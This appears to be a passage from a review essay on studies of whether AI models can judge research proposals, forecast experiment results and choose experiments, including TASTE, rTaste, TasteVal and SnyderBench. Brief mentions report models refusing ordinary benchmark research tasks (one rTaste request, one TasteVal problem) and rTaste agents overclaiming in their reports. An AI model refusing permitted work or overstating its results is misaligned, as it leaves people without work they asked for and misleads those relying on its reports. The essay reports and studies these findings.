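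Models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the ordinary prompt, approving 35% of the unsound plans and 75% of the sound ones, but under the strict prompt it rejected every plan. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt than without it. The researcher could test a prompt on old plans whose outcomes she knows before relying on it for new ones.

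Models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced parts of 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approvals fell from 77 to 1. Plans that look reasonable but have a subtler fault are harder to judge. The soil scientist's first test, in which the same farms appeared in both the training and test data, is probably one of these. An agent built to search the literature still approved about two thirds of the unsound plans at its most balanced setting.

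One weakness of the benchmark is that the conference reviewers had read the whole paper. Some may have given a low soundness score because the results were poor, which no one could have known from the plan. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each plan, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would agree, or whether people would make fewer mistakes than the models.

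An unsound plan can also contain a good idea. If a plan leaves out an important comparison or uses the wrong measure, it usually makes sense to improve the plan. So even a correct rejection on this benchmark is not always a reason to drop the idea.

### Models rarely predict that nothing will happen

Someone deciding whether to pursue an idea also needs to hear that the effect may not exist. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the current results of the survey of 6,749 scientists that Evans described. The researchers took the central puzzle and its background from each scientist's own paper, asked 26 models to propose hypotheses, and counted the null hypotheses.

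Models occasionally proposed a null hypothesis, contrary to Evans's earlier account, but every model did so far less often than the scientists, who proposed one in only 0.8% of their papers. In 90.6% of the papers where the scientists had proposed one, no model did.

Colleagues would seldom suggest a null hypothesis either, at least in print, where the human rate is 0.8%. Bao and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about failure stays unpublished in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and laboratory conversations. Models therefore have little of it to learn from. A researcher can partly compensate for this by asking a model for the opposite hypothesis. In Wason's number game, telling models to work out both a rule and its reverse helped those that reasoned before answering.

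The same study found that models rarely rejected ideas when they acted as judges. Three models rated hypotheses on a nine-point scale, using the instructions that the scientists had received. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and prompting them to use extreme scores made little difference. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

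Two models also rated hypotheses by other models as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36. No ratings by scientists supported this preference. The preference would be a serious fault in a system where one agent proposes ideas and another screens them, because the screening agent would tend to favour the ideas it is supposed to filter. But all three judges date from 2025, and newer models may use the scale better.

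### Ideas that looked better on paper

Human experts also misjudge proposals. In an earlier experiment, specialists in language technology rated a model's ideas as more novel and exciting than researchers' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out some of those ideas to see whether the advantage would last.

In the study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea without being told its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

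| Average score out of 10 | On paper | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, model ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, model ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure that the two sets of reviews shared, and the advantage the model's ideas had as proposals disappeared. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

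Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a model from 2024, and every idea concerned ways of prompting language models, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models or in other fields. Its evidence about judges is less dated, because the reviewers who overrated the model's ideas had relevant expertise.

In their comments, many reviewers of the proposals assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method hardly improved on a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. The proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these faults, though some were already present in the proposals.

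Some of the model's proposals were also too ambitious. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to judge the results, which a reviewer singled out as a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised that choice. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the model's 24 ideas and from none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

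On most measures, an idea's score as a written proposal was only weakly correlated with its score after the experiments. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and a researcher picks the highest-scoring of ten proposals. She can expect her choice to be about 0.3 standard deviations better than the average proposal. If she instead prototypes all ten, and the results have a correlation of 0.6 with the eventual outcome, she can expect the best-scoring idea to be about 0.9 standard deviations above average. An hour on each prototype would be worthwhile if the full project takes months.

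This limit applies to any judge, human or machine, who hasn't seen results. A model might still predict results better than people do, but experts' opinions of its choices can't establish that. To find out, researchers have to run the experiments, as some have done after asking agents to rank them.

### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Many proposals never lead to experiments, and in some fields even finished work is hard to score. Research on the safety of future AI systems is one such field, because those systems do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, therefore tested whether models can predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

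The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have inspired them. The team edited these questions, added some of its own, and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals for each question, and automatic and human selection reduced them to three per question, or 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each question's proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The team kept a pair of proposals for the benchmark only if it met three conditions:

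- After the discussion, one researcher had strong confidence in their judgment of both proposals.
- That researcher's scores for the two differed by at least two points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs. The confident researcher's preference counts as the right answer, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models they tested, agreed with it 60% of the time.

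With so few pairs, each model's score has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way. Fable 5's interval runs from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 70%. The best score among 19 models also tends to overstate that model's ability. If every model had guessed independently at random, the top score would still have been about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is therefore weak evidence that it can do the task at all.

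There are some signs that Fable 5 can judge research proposals before any experiment is run. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and no other model improved so clearly both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one by one. When the prompt included the questions that the proposals were meant to answer, Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Humans scored an estimated 76% and 82%, respectively.

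The models' explanations suggest a reason. They tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them to judge the quality of the research. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though this result is rough because there were only 18 pairs. Researchers often have several ideas for solving one problem, and they might get better advice by describing the ideas and leaving out the problem.

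### Why agreement with experts is an imperfect yardstick

The 77% applies only to choices that at least one researcher found easy. Before the discussions and the filtering, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all judgments was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, and higher still when the two scores were far apart.

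The labels also depend heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied the right answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning that person's preferences. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%.

Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on such a test. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it 87% of the time. Two researchers would then agree on about 77% of the pairs, and a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. If the researchers also overrate the same technique, the perfect judge would lose further points by disagreeing with them about it.

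Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements between the researchers by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. A careful model could correct a misreading, and a prototype might settle a factual dispute, but neither could resolve a disagreement about how much novelty matters.

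A small trial in December 2025 shows how uncertain such choices are. An earlier system wrote 40 proposals, and the three researchers entered the two they considered best in a real selection round for the fellowship, alongside proposals by human researchers. They did not tell the selectors that a model had written two of the proposals. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

Other benchmarks avoid asking for opinions but have different problems. *TastyBench* used the speed at which papers gain citations, a measure it describes as flawed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models only literature available by 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates what researchers will do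 next, so it would penalize a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of and reward a fashionable mistake.

### Better studies of less valuable questions

A model might be good at designing a study but bad at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) separates these skills with a test called SnyderBench. James Snyder is a leading political economist who supervised Andy Hall's PhD and later wrote papers with him. Hall and Myers showed summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers to 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

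Doctoral students in the field and AI graders then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published studies, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach them more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

Early models usually proposed something simple, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, even though those states may differ in many other ways. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models' designs beat Snyder's. These models had begun to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to expose similar groups to different conditions, much as a random draw would. For example, a researcher might compare districts where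 a candidate barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost.

The graders found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, and this was still mostly true of the newest models. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or that the quality of a question may be too vague for a model to aim at. People may even value a question partly because a person asked it.

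Graders may disagree on individual pairs and still prefer Snyder's questions overall. If two graders each prefer his question in 70% of pairs, but which pairs those are varies randomly between them, they will agree only 58% of the time. Both could be right that his questions are better on the whole, but their verdicts would still be of little use to a researcher deciding which of two particular questions to drop.

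The result about designs also needs some caution. Snyder published many of his papers decades ago, when methods and data were more limited, and the models had his work as an example. He had also carried out his studies, while nobody has carried out the ones the models proposed. A proposal can rely on records that turn out to be incomplete, or on a close election that differs from others in some important way. Graders tend to miss such problems until someone does the study, as Si and colleagues found with other kinds of research.

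Even so, the split between design and question helps a researcher decide what to hand over to a model. She could choose the question herself, ask the model for five ways to study it, and then check whether the necessary data exist. If none of the five is feasible, she has a better reason to drop the idea than if she had considered only one design.

### Whether the gap is closing

The safety proposals are too few to show how models compare with researchers at these choices. After removing the four most common proposals, Fable 5 trailed the researchers by only eight points, which could easily be due to chance. Someone who expects models to take over these choices could fairly say that the measured disadvantage here is small and comes from few examples, and might add that it is shrinking. But the test was too small to establish that the true gap is small, because Fable 5's confidence interval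 includes both scores close to the researchers' and the score expected from pure guessing.

Scores on the safety benchmark show no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model from July 2026, scored 51%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, citing the 69% on pairs from different questions. They tested no models released after July 2026, so their results can't show whether Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models have already closed it.

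Progress is much clearer in designing studies. The political science results show it, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 now exceeds an expert baseline at designing machine-learning experiments once someone has chosen the problem. At least in these two fields, a person who insists on designing every experiment because models lack taste is relying on outdated evidence.

Models can also learn expert preferences directly. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. When tested on new pairs, the biology version picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel in 69% of pairs, and the one rated more likely to be true in 67%. General-purpose models did little better than chance when they rated the hypotheses one at a time, and reached 53% to 61% when they compared two directly.

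The team also calculated that independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The trained model scored higher, but on a different task, so the figures don't establish that it is better than a human colleague. The reviewers were judging complete papers, and each side of a comparison could combine the opinions of different people, some stricter than others. The model had to predict one scientist's preferences at a time between short hypotheses. Its result does show that a good part of expert preference follows patterns that a model can learn from enough ratings.

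Those patterns include the experts' own biases. Scientists in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their earlier work, and they gave the chance of being right more than twice as much weight as novelty. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the models' hypotheses, even though they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true. A model that predicted the scientists' choices perfectly would repeat their biases, and a researcher who used it to screen her ideas might drop the unfamiliar ones that her colleagues would have turned down.

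## Choosing which experiment to run

Experts' opinions of proposals don't reliably show whether a model chooses experiments well, so two studies from October 2026 ran the experiments that models proposed. Their results seem to conflict. In one, an agent's favourite among its own experiments was not measurably better than the first one it wrote down. In the other, the best model designed experiments better than human experts did. Both studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so a difference between models can't explain the different results.

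### Five experiments from each paper

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven papers on language technology from August and September 2026, which were so new that there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of four copies (two proposers, a critic and a lead), and had to propose five prototypes each time. One model's provider refused a request, which left 415 experiments instead of 420.

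Before any of the five experiments ran, the agent wrote a registration for each one. Each registration gave the hypothesis, the method, the closest earlier work and a registered event, which is a single statistic passing a threshold set in advance. The agent then estimated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing.

A separate agent tried to run every experiment, including those at the bottom of the ranking, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. A fresh machine then reran the code, and the number it produced was used to determine whether the event had occurred. Only three of the 415 experiments failed to produce a number.

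Three models audited the results. They called an experiment sound if it followed its registration and its evidence was valid, and valuable if it earned 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 3. An experiment counted as new if neither of two judging models found close earlier work. The models rated 194 of the experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. Single agents produced these for about $8 each, including the cost of running them. Teams produced slightly more good experiments per attempt, but the difference could be due to chance, and they cost over 50% more.

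Many of the experiments were predictable choices. Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-ups to each paper without any further reading, and 44% of the 415 experiments matched an item on those lists. For one paper, the four larger models listed the same check first in all eight attempts. A later review, also by models, found that only 73 of the 194 good experiments went beyond the paper with an idea few researchers would have listed.

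### Scoring a forecast

The beehive idea shows how to score such a forecast. The registered event might be that the program gets at least nine of the twelve hives right. An agent that has examined the recordings might give this a 70% chance, while a fresh copy of the same model that has read only the plan might give it 40%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the program gets eight hives right, the event has not occurred, so the agent scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the fresh copy does better with 0.4² = 0.16. If the program gets nine right, the agent does better, scoring 0.09 against the fresh copy's 0.36.

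It is hard to judge a forecaster from one result, so researchers average the scores over many events. Forecasters do best on this average by giving their honest estimates. If events of this kind occur 40% of the time, a forecaster who always says 40% will average 0.24, while one who always says 70% will average a worse 0.33.

In rTaste, 37% of the registered events occurred. The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for giving every experiment the average rate from the other six papers. The agents' score is about what you would get by sorting the experiments into two equal groups, with event rates of 57% and 17%, and forecasting those rates. So the agents could usefully distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

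The fresh copies did almost as well, though they had seen only the paper and the registrations. The agents' scores were 0.006 lower on average, where lower is better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher. Searching the literature and reading the paper's code had not measurably improved the agents' forecasts. This may be partly due to the design, because each registration had to contain everything another agent would need, and so included much of what its author had learned.

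The agents often overclaimed in their reports, but their forecasts were not always overconfident. On average, four of the models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low. Averaging the forecasts of six fresh models gave the best score, 0.179, and a researcher could do the same at little cost.

### What a missed threshold means

Whether an event occurs depends a good deal on where the agent sets the threshold. In four attempts at one paper, agents tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewing models rated all four results as supporting the hypothesis. However, the event occurred only for the three agents that had required a difference of 5 percentage points, and not for the fourth, which had required 8.

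Agents also differed in what they compared with the threshold. If an experiment finds an improvement of 6 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 10, the estimate passes a threshold of 5 but the lower end of the interval does not. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually chose the stricter comparison. Their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two GPT models proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of, so counting passes alone would be a misleading way to compare the quality of the models' ideas.

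So a missed threshold is often a poor reason to drop an idea. Of the 369 sound experiments, 234 missed their thresholds, and the reviewers saw no clear evidence either way in half of those. A researcher who dropped every idea that missed would drop about 117 ideas after inconclusive tests. She would also keep about 27 ideas whose tests had passed without giving clear evidence. The education researcher's rule for the school bus avoids both mistakes because it uses the whole confidence interval and allows a third verdict, "untested".

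### The agent's first choice

After the experiments had run, the auditors ranked the five in each set by the value of their evidence. The experiment the agent had ranked first was also the auditors' top choice in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. The experiment the agent had written first did about as well. The first-ranked experiment had an advantage of only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The interval is wide, so the agent's ranking may have a benefit that seven papers were too few to detect.

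The agents largely ranked their experiments in the order they wrote them, and they tended to write obvious ones first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. The registered event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices, so the agents favoured experiments that were more likely to come out as planned. The auditors also tended to prefer such experiments, mostly because they gave clearer evidence. Some of the 38% may therefore reflect a shared preference for safe experiments.

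By another measure, the first choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. This hardly matters when proposing and running all five costs about $15, because the researcher can run them all and look at the results. Asking a fresh copy to choose could even do harm. Its first choice was original less often than a random pick would be, so a researcher who kept only its top choices would tend to drop her most unusual ideas.

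The agents had little reason to rank their experiments carefully, because every one would run anyway. Kanke suggests giving them a limited budget to divide among their own experiments. They might rank better if the ranking determined which experiments ran, though nobody has shown this yet.

### Models marking models

All of rTaste's labels came from models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under study. As one check, Kanke had another model plant a defect in each of ten copied experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms about the originals. They agreed moderately well about which experiments were valuable, but one pair agreed hardly more often than chance on whether an experiment had followed its registration. Of the two models that judged novelty, one found 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work and the other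 found 298. The figure of 194 could therefore change considerably with different judges.

No people did the same task, so nobody knows whether a scientist's first choice would match the auditors' favourite more than 38% of the time. It might not, because safety researchers often disagreed with each other about proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues.

### Eight problems and one programmer

The other study did compare models with people. Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe built TasteVal around eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt at a problem gets a score, and experts fall far short of the best possible one.

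The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports the result without comment or advice. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the tested model's own coding skill doesn't affect its result. The researcher sees a score after each experiment and designs the next one, until it has used 40 hours on one GPU. Its final result is measured on test data it never sees.

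Twenty models attempted the problems, normally six times each. At least two experts also attempted each problem, from a group of 24 who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the relevant field beforehand, and had to design their experiments without help from AI. The best human attempt at each problem became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard because it compares a model's typical run with the best of about three people.

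### Saving computing time

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of compute to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run. If a model ends below the expert after 40 hours, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. TasteVal combines the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a 2 on one problem and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

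Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means reaching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to a range of about 35 to 9 hours. The figure is partly indirect because the study measures the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and then converts the result. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also outperformed the experts, but their intervals include 1, so chance could explain the difference. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's run, most of which was salary.

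The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration. The scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 averages 1.14 on this scale.

Both trends can be true because progress on a problem slows down over time. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1. A model that scores 11% higher at every point will reach 1 after 20 hours and 1.11 after 40. Its final score is only slightly higher, but its compute multiplier is 2 because it reaches 1 in half the time. The faster trend matters more to a researcher who is short of computing time, and the slower one matters more to a researcher who wants a much better result.

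Eight problems is also a very small sample. The multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, which is why the intervals are so wide. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight. Sherburn is more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier. The problems are private, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't examine them.

The experts may also have been at some disadvantage because they had to describe every experiment to the programmer instead of coding it themselves. A monitor rejected about one in nine of their descriptions, mostly for leaving out necessary details, though rejections used no computing time. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well with the separate programmer as when it wrote its own code, but the study didn't make that comparison with people.

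### How people and models gave up on experiments

The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which is how a useless change can survive in a loop like Karpathy's. The final test data limited how much this distorted the comparison, because a lucky gain in the visible score would not reliably carry over to that data.

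Experts also stopped more of their experiments partway through.

| Researcher | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert on each problem | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, made to think between experiments | 22.9 | 3.4 |

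People usually changed one thing at a time, so an early bad result was reason enough to stop. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea while the experiment was running. When it did cancel an experiment, it was usually because of a software fault.

The last row comes from a scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the experiment had ended. In many of these runs, the model wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result and set its own conditions for stopping the experiment. It also cancelled nearly three times as many experiments. Its compute multiplier rose by 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, and the total cost rose by 53%. The extra thinking may also have helped in other ways, such as by widening the literature search.

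### Foresight and feedback

The two studies asked for different kinds of judgement.

| | rTaste | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | The model | People |
| When the model made its choices | Before any results | After each result, for the next experiment |
| What counted as a good choice | Three models' view of its value | A score on hidden test data |
| What the model had to beat | Chance, the experiment written first and a fresh copy | The best expert attempt on each problem |

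A researcher in TasteVal can be wrong about many experiments and still do well, because the score soon shows which ones didn't help. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in a run. If only 40% had helped, it would still have had nearly ten improvements to build on. The agents in rTaste, by contrast, ranked their experiments once, with no results they could use to correct the ranking.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much earlier results help. They collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of changes it had not seen, in some tests giving it records of other experiments on the same system. Across five systems, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with them.

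The records also improved the choice of which experiments to run. In one test, the model had to pick three of 16 changes to a small language model. The best of three random picks fell short of the best available change by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. The best of the model's own picks fell short by only 0.0028 without the records, and the records cut that gap by three quarters, to 0.0007.

Records helped more than a better model or longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on that same system, and the weakest with records (a correlation of 0.64) slightly beat the strongest without them (0.62). Most of the tests supplied more than a hundred records, which few people have at the start of exploratory research. But on one system, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. A researcher should therefore give a model the results of everything she has tried, including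 the failures, before asking it what to try next.

Opus 5 predicted fairly well even without records, which makes the weak rankings in rTaste seem more surprising. One likely reason for the difference is that Opus 5's candidates differed a lot from one another and had a single measurable effect. An agent in rTaste had to predict what would happen and also judge which of five experiments was most worth pursuing. It had already thought all five worth proposing, and finding the best of five reasonable candidates is harder than telling good ones from bad ones.

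### Dropping an idea because of a forecast

A forecast saves the most work when it leads someone to skip an experiment. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested such forecasts on 288 ideas for improving programs in eight machine-learning competitions. To get a mix of successes and failures, they told the models that wrote the ideas to aim for a better score half the time and a worse score the other half. The ideas meant to lower the score still had to sound like honest proposals.

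Claude Opus 5.5, the best of five forecasters, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. By the study's estimate, running only the idea it ranked highest would, on average, bring about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others' ideas, which is encouraging because Bao and colleagues had found a preference for model-written hypotheses.

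A researcher relying on predictions that are 82% accurate would still drop some good ideas. If she has 100 ideas, half of which would help, and the errors fall evenly on good and bad ideas, she would drop nine of the 50 good ones. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to worsen a program that identifies dog breeds. The change limited how closely the initial classifier could fit its training examples. Opus 5.5 predicted a large fall in the score, but the score rose by nearly as much.

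All five models also underestimated the size of large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a gain of about 1.2. A researcher who runs only the ideas with a large predicted gain will therefore miss some worth testing, unless she lowers her threshold.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help decide which ideas to run first but can't replace running them. They ran each idea only once, so some apparent forecasting errors may be noise in the results. The programs were also small enough to train in minutes, and a bad forecast does little harm when the experiment it would replace is so short.

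### When the score is hidden

Outside competitions and benchmarks, researchers often have to decide how to measure progress. TasteVal tested models in this situation by hiding the score on four of its problems. The models were told that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and they received no scores. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5.

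With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, both figures fell, as one would expect if much of the models' success came from feedback. Without the score, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data to test on, but the results often predicted the real score poorly, much as the soil scientist's agent was misled by photographs from farms it had already seen.

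Even in the hidden-score version, someone else had chosen the problem for the models. Models have done less well relative to people when they also had to choose the problem. This was true of the value of their political science questions and of the more than 90,000 proposals in *IdeaTaste*.

Sherburn also looked for original ideas in TasteVal. A model classified 540 of the solutions that the tested models had submitted as their best, and found none with a major component new to the literature. Most adjusted a known method or combined several. The experts' solutions contained nothing wholly new either, so the lack of originality may be due as much to the problems as to the models. On problems like these, a researcher can do very well by choosing sensibly among known methods and dropping those that don't help.

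TasteVal did not test whether a model would give up on a problem, because its rules required every researcher to continue until the computing budget ran out. Opus 5.5 could abandon any experiment or method, but it could not stop after ten of its forty hours and report that the problem wasn't worth more time.
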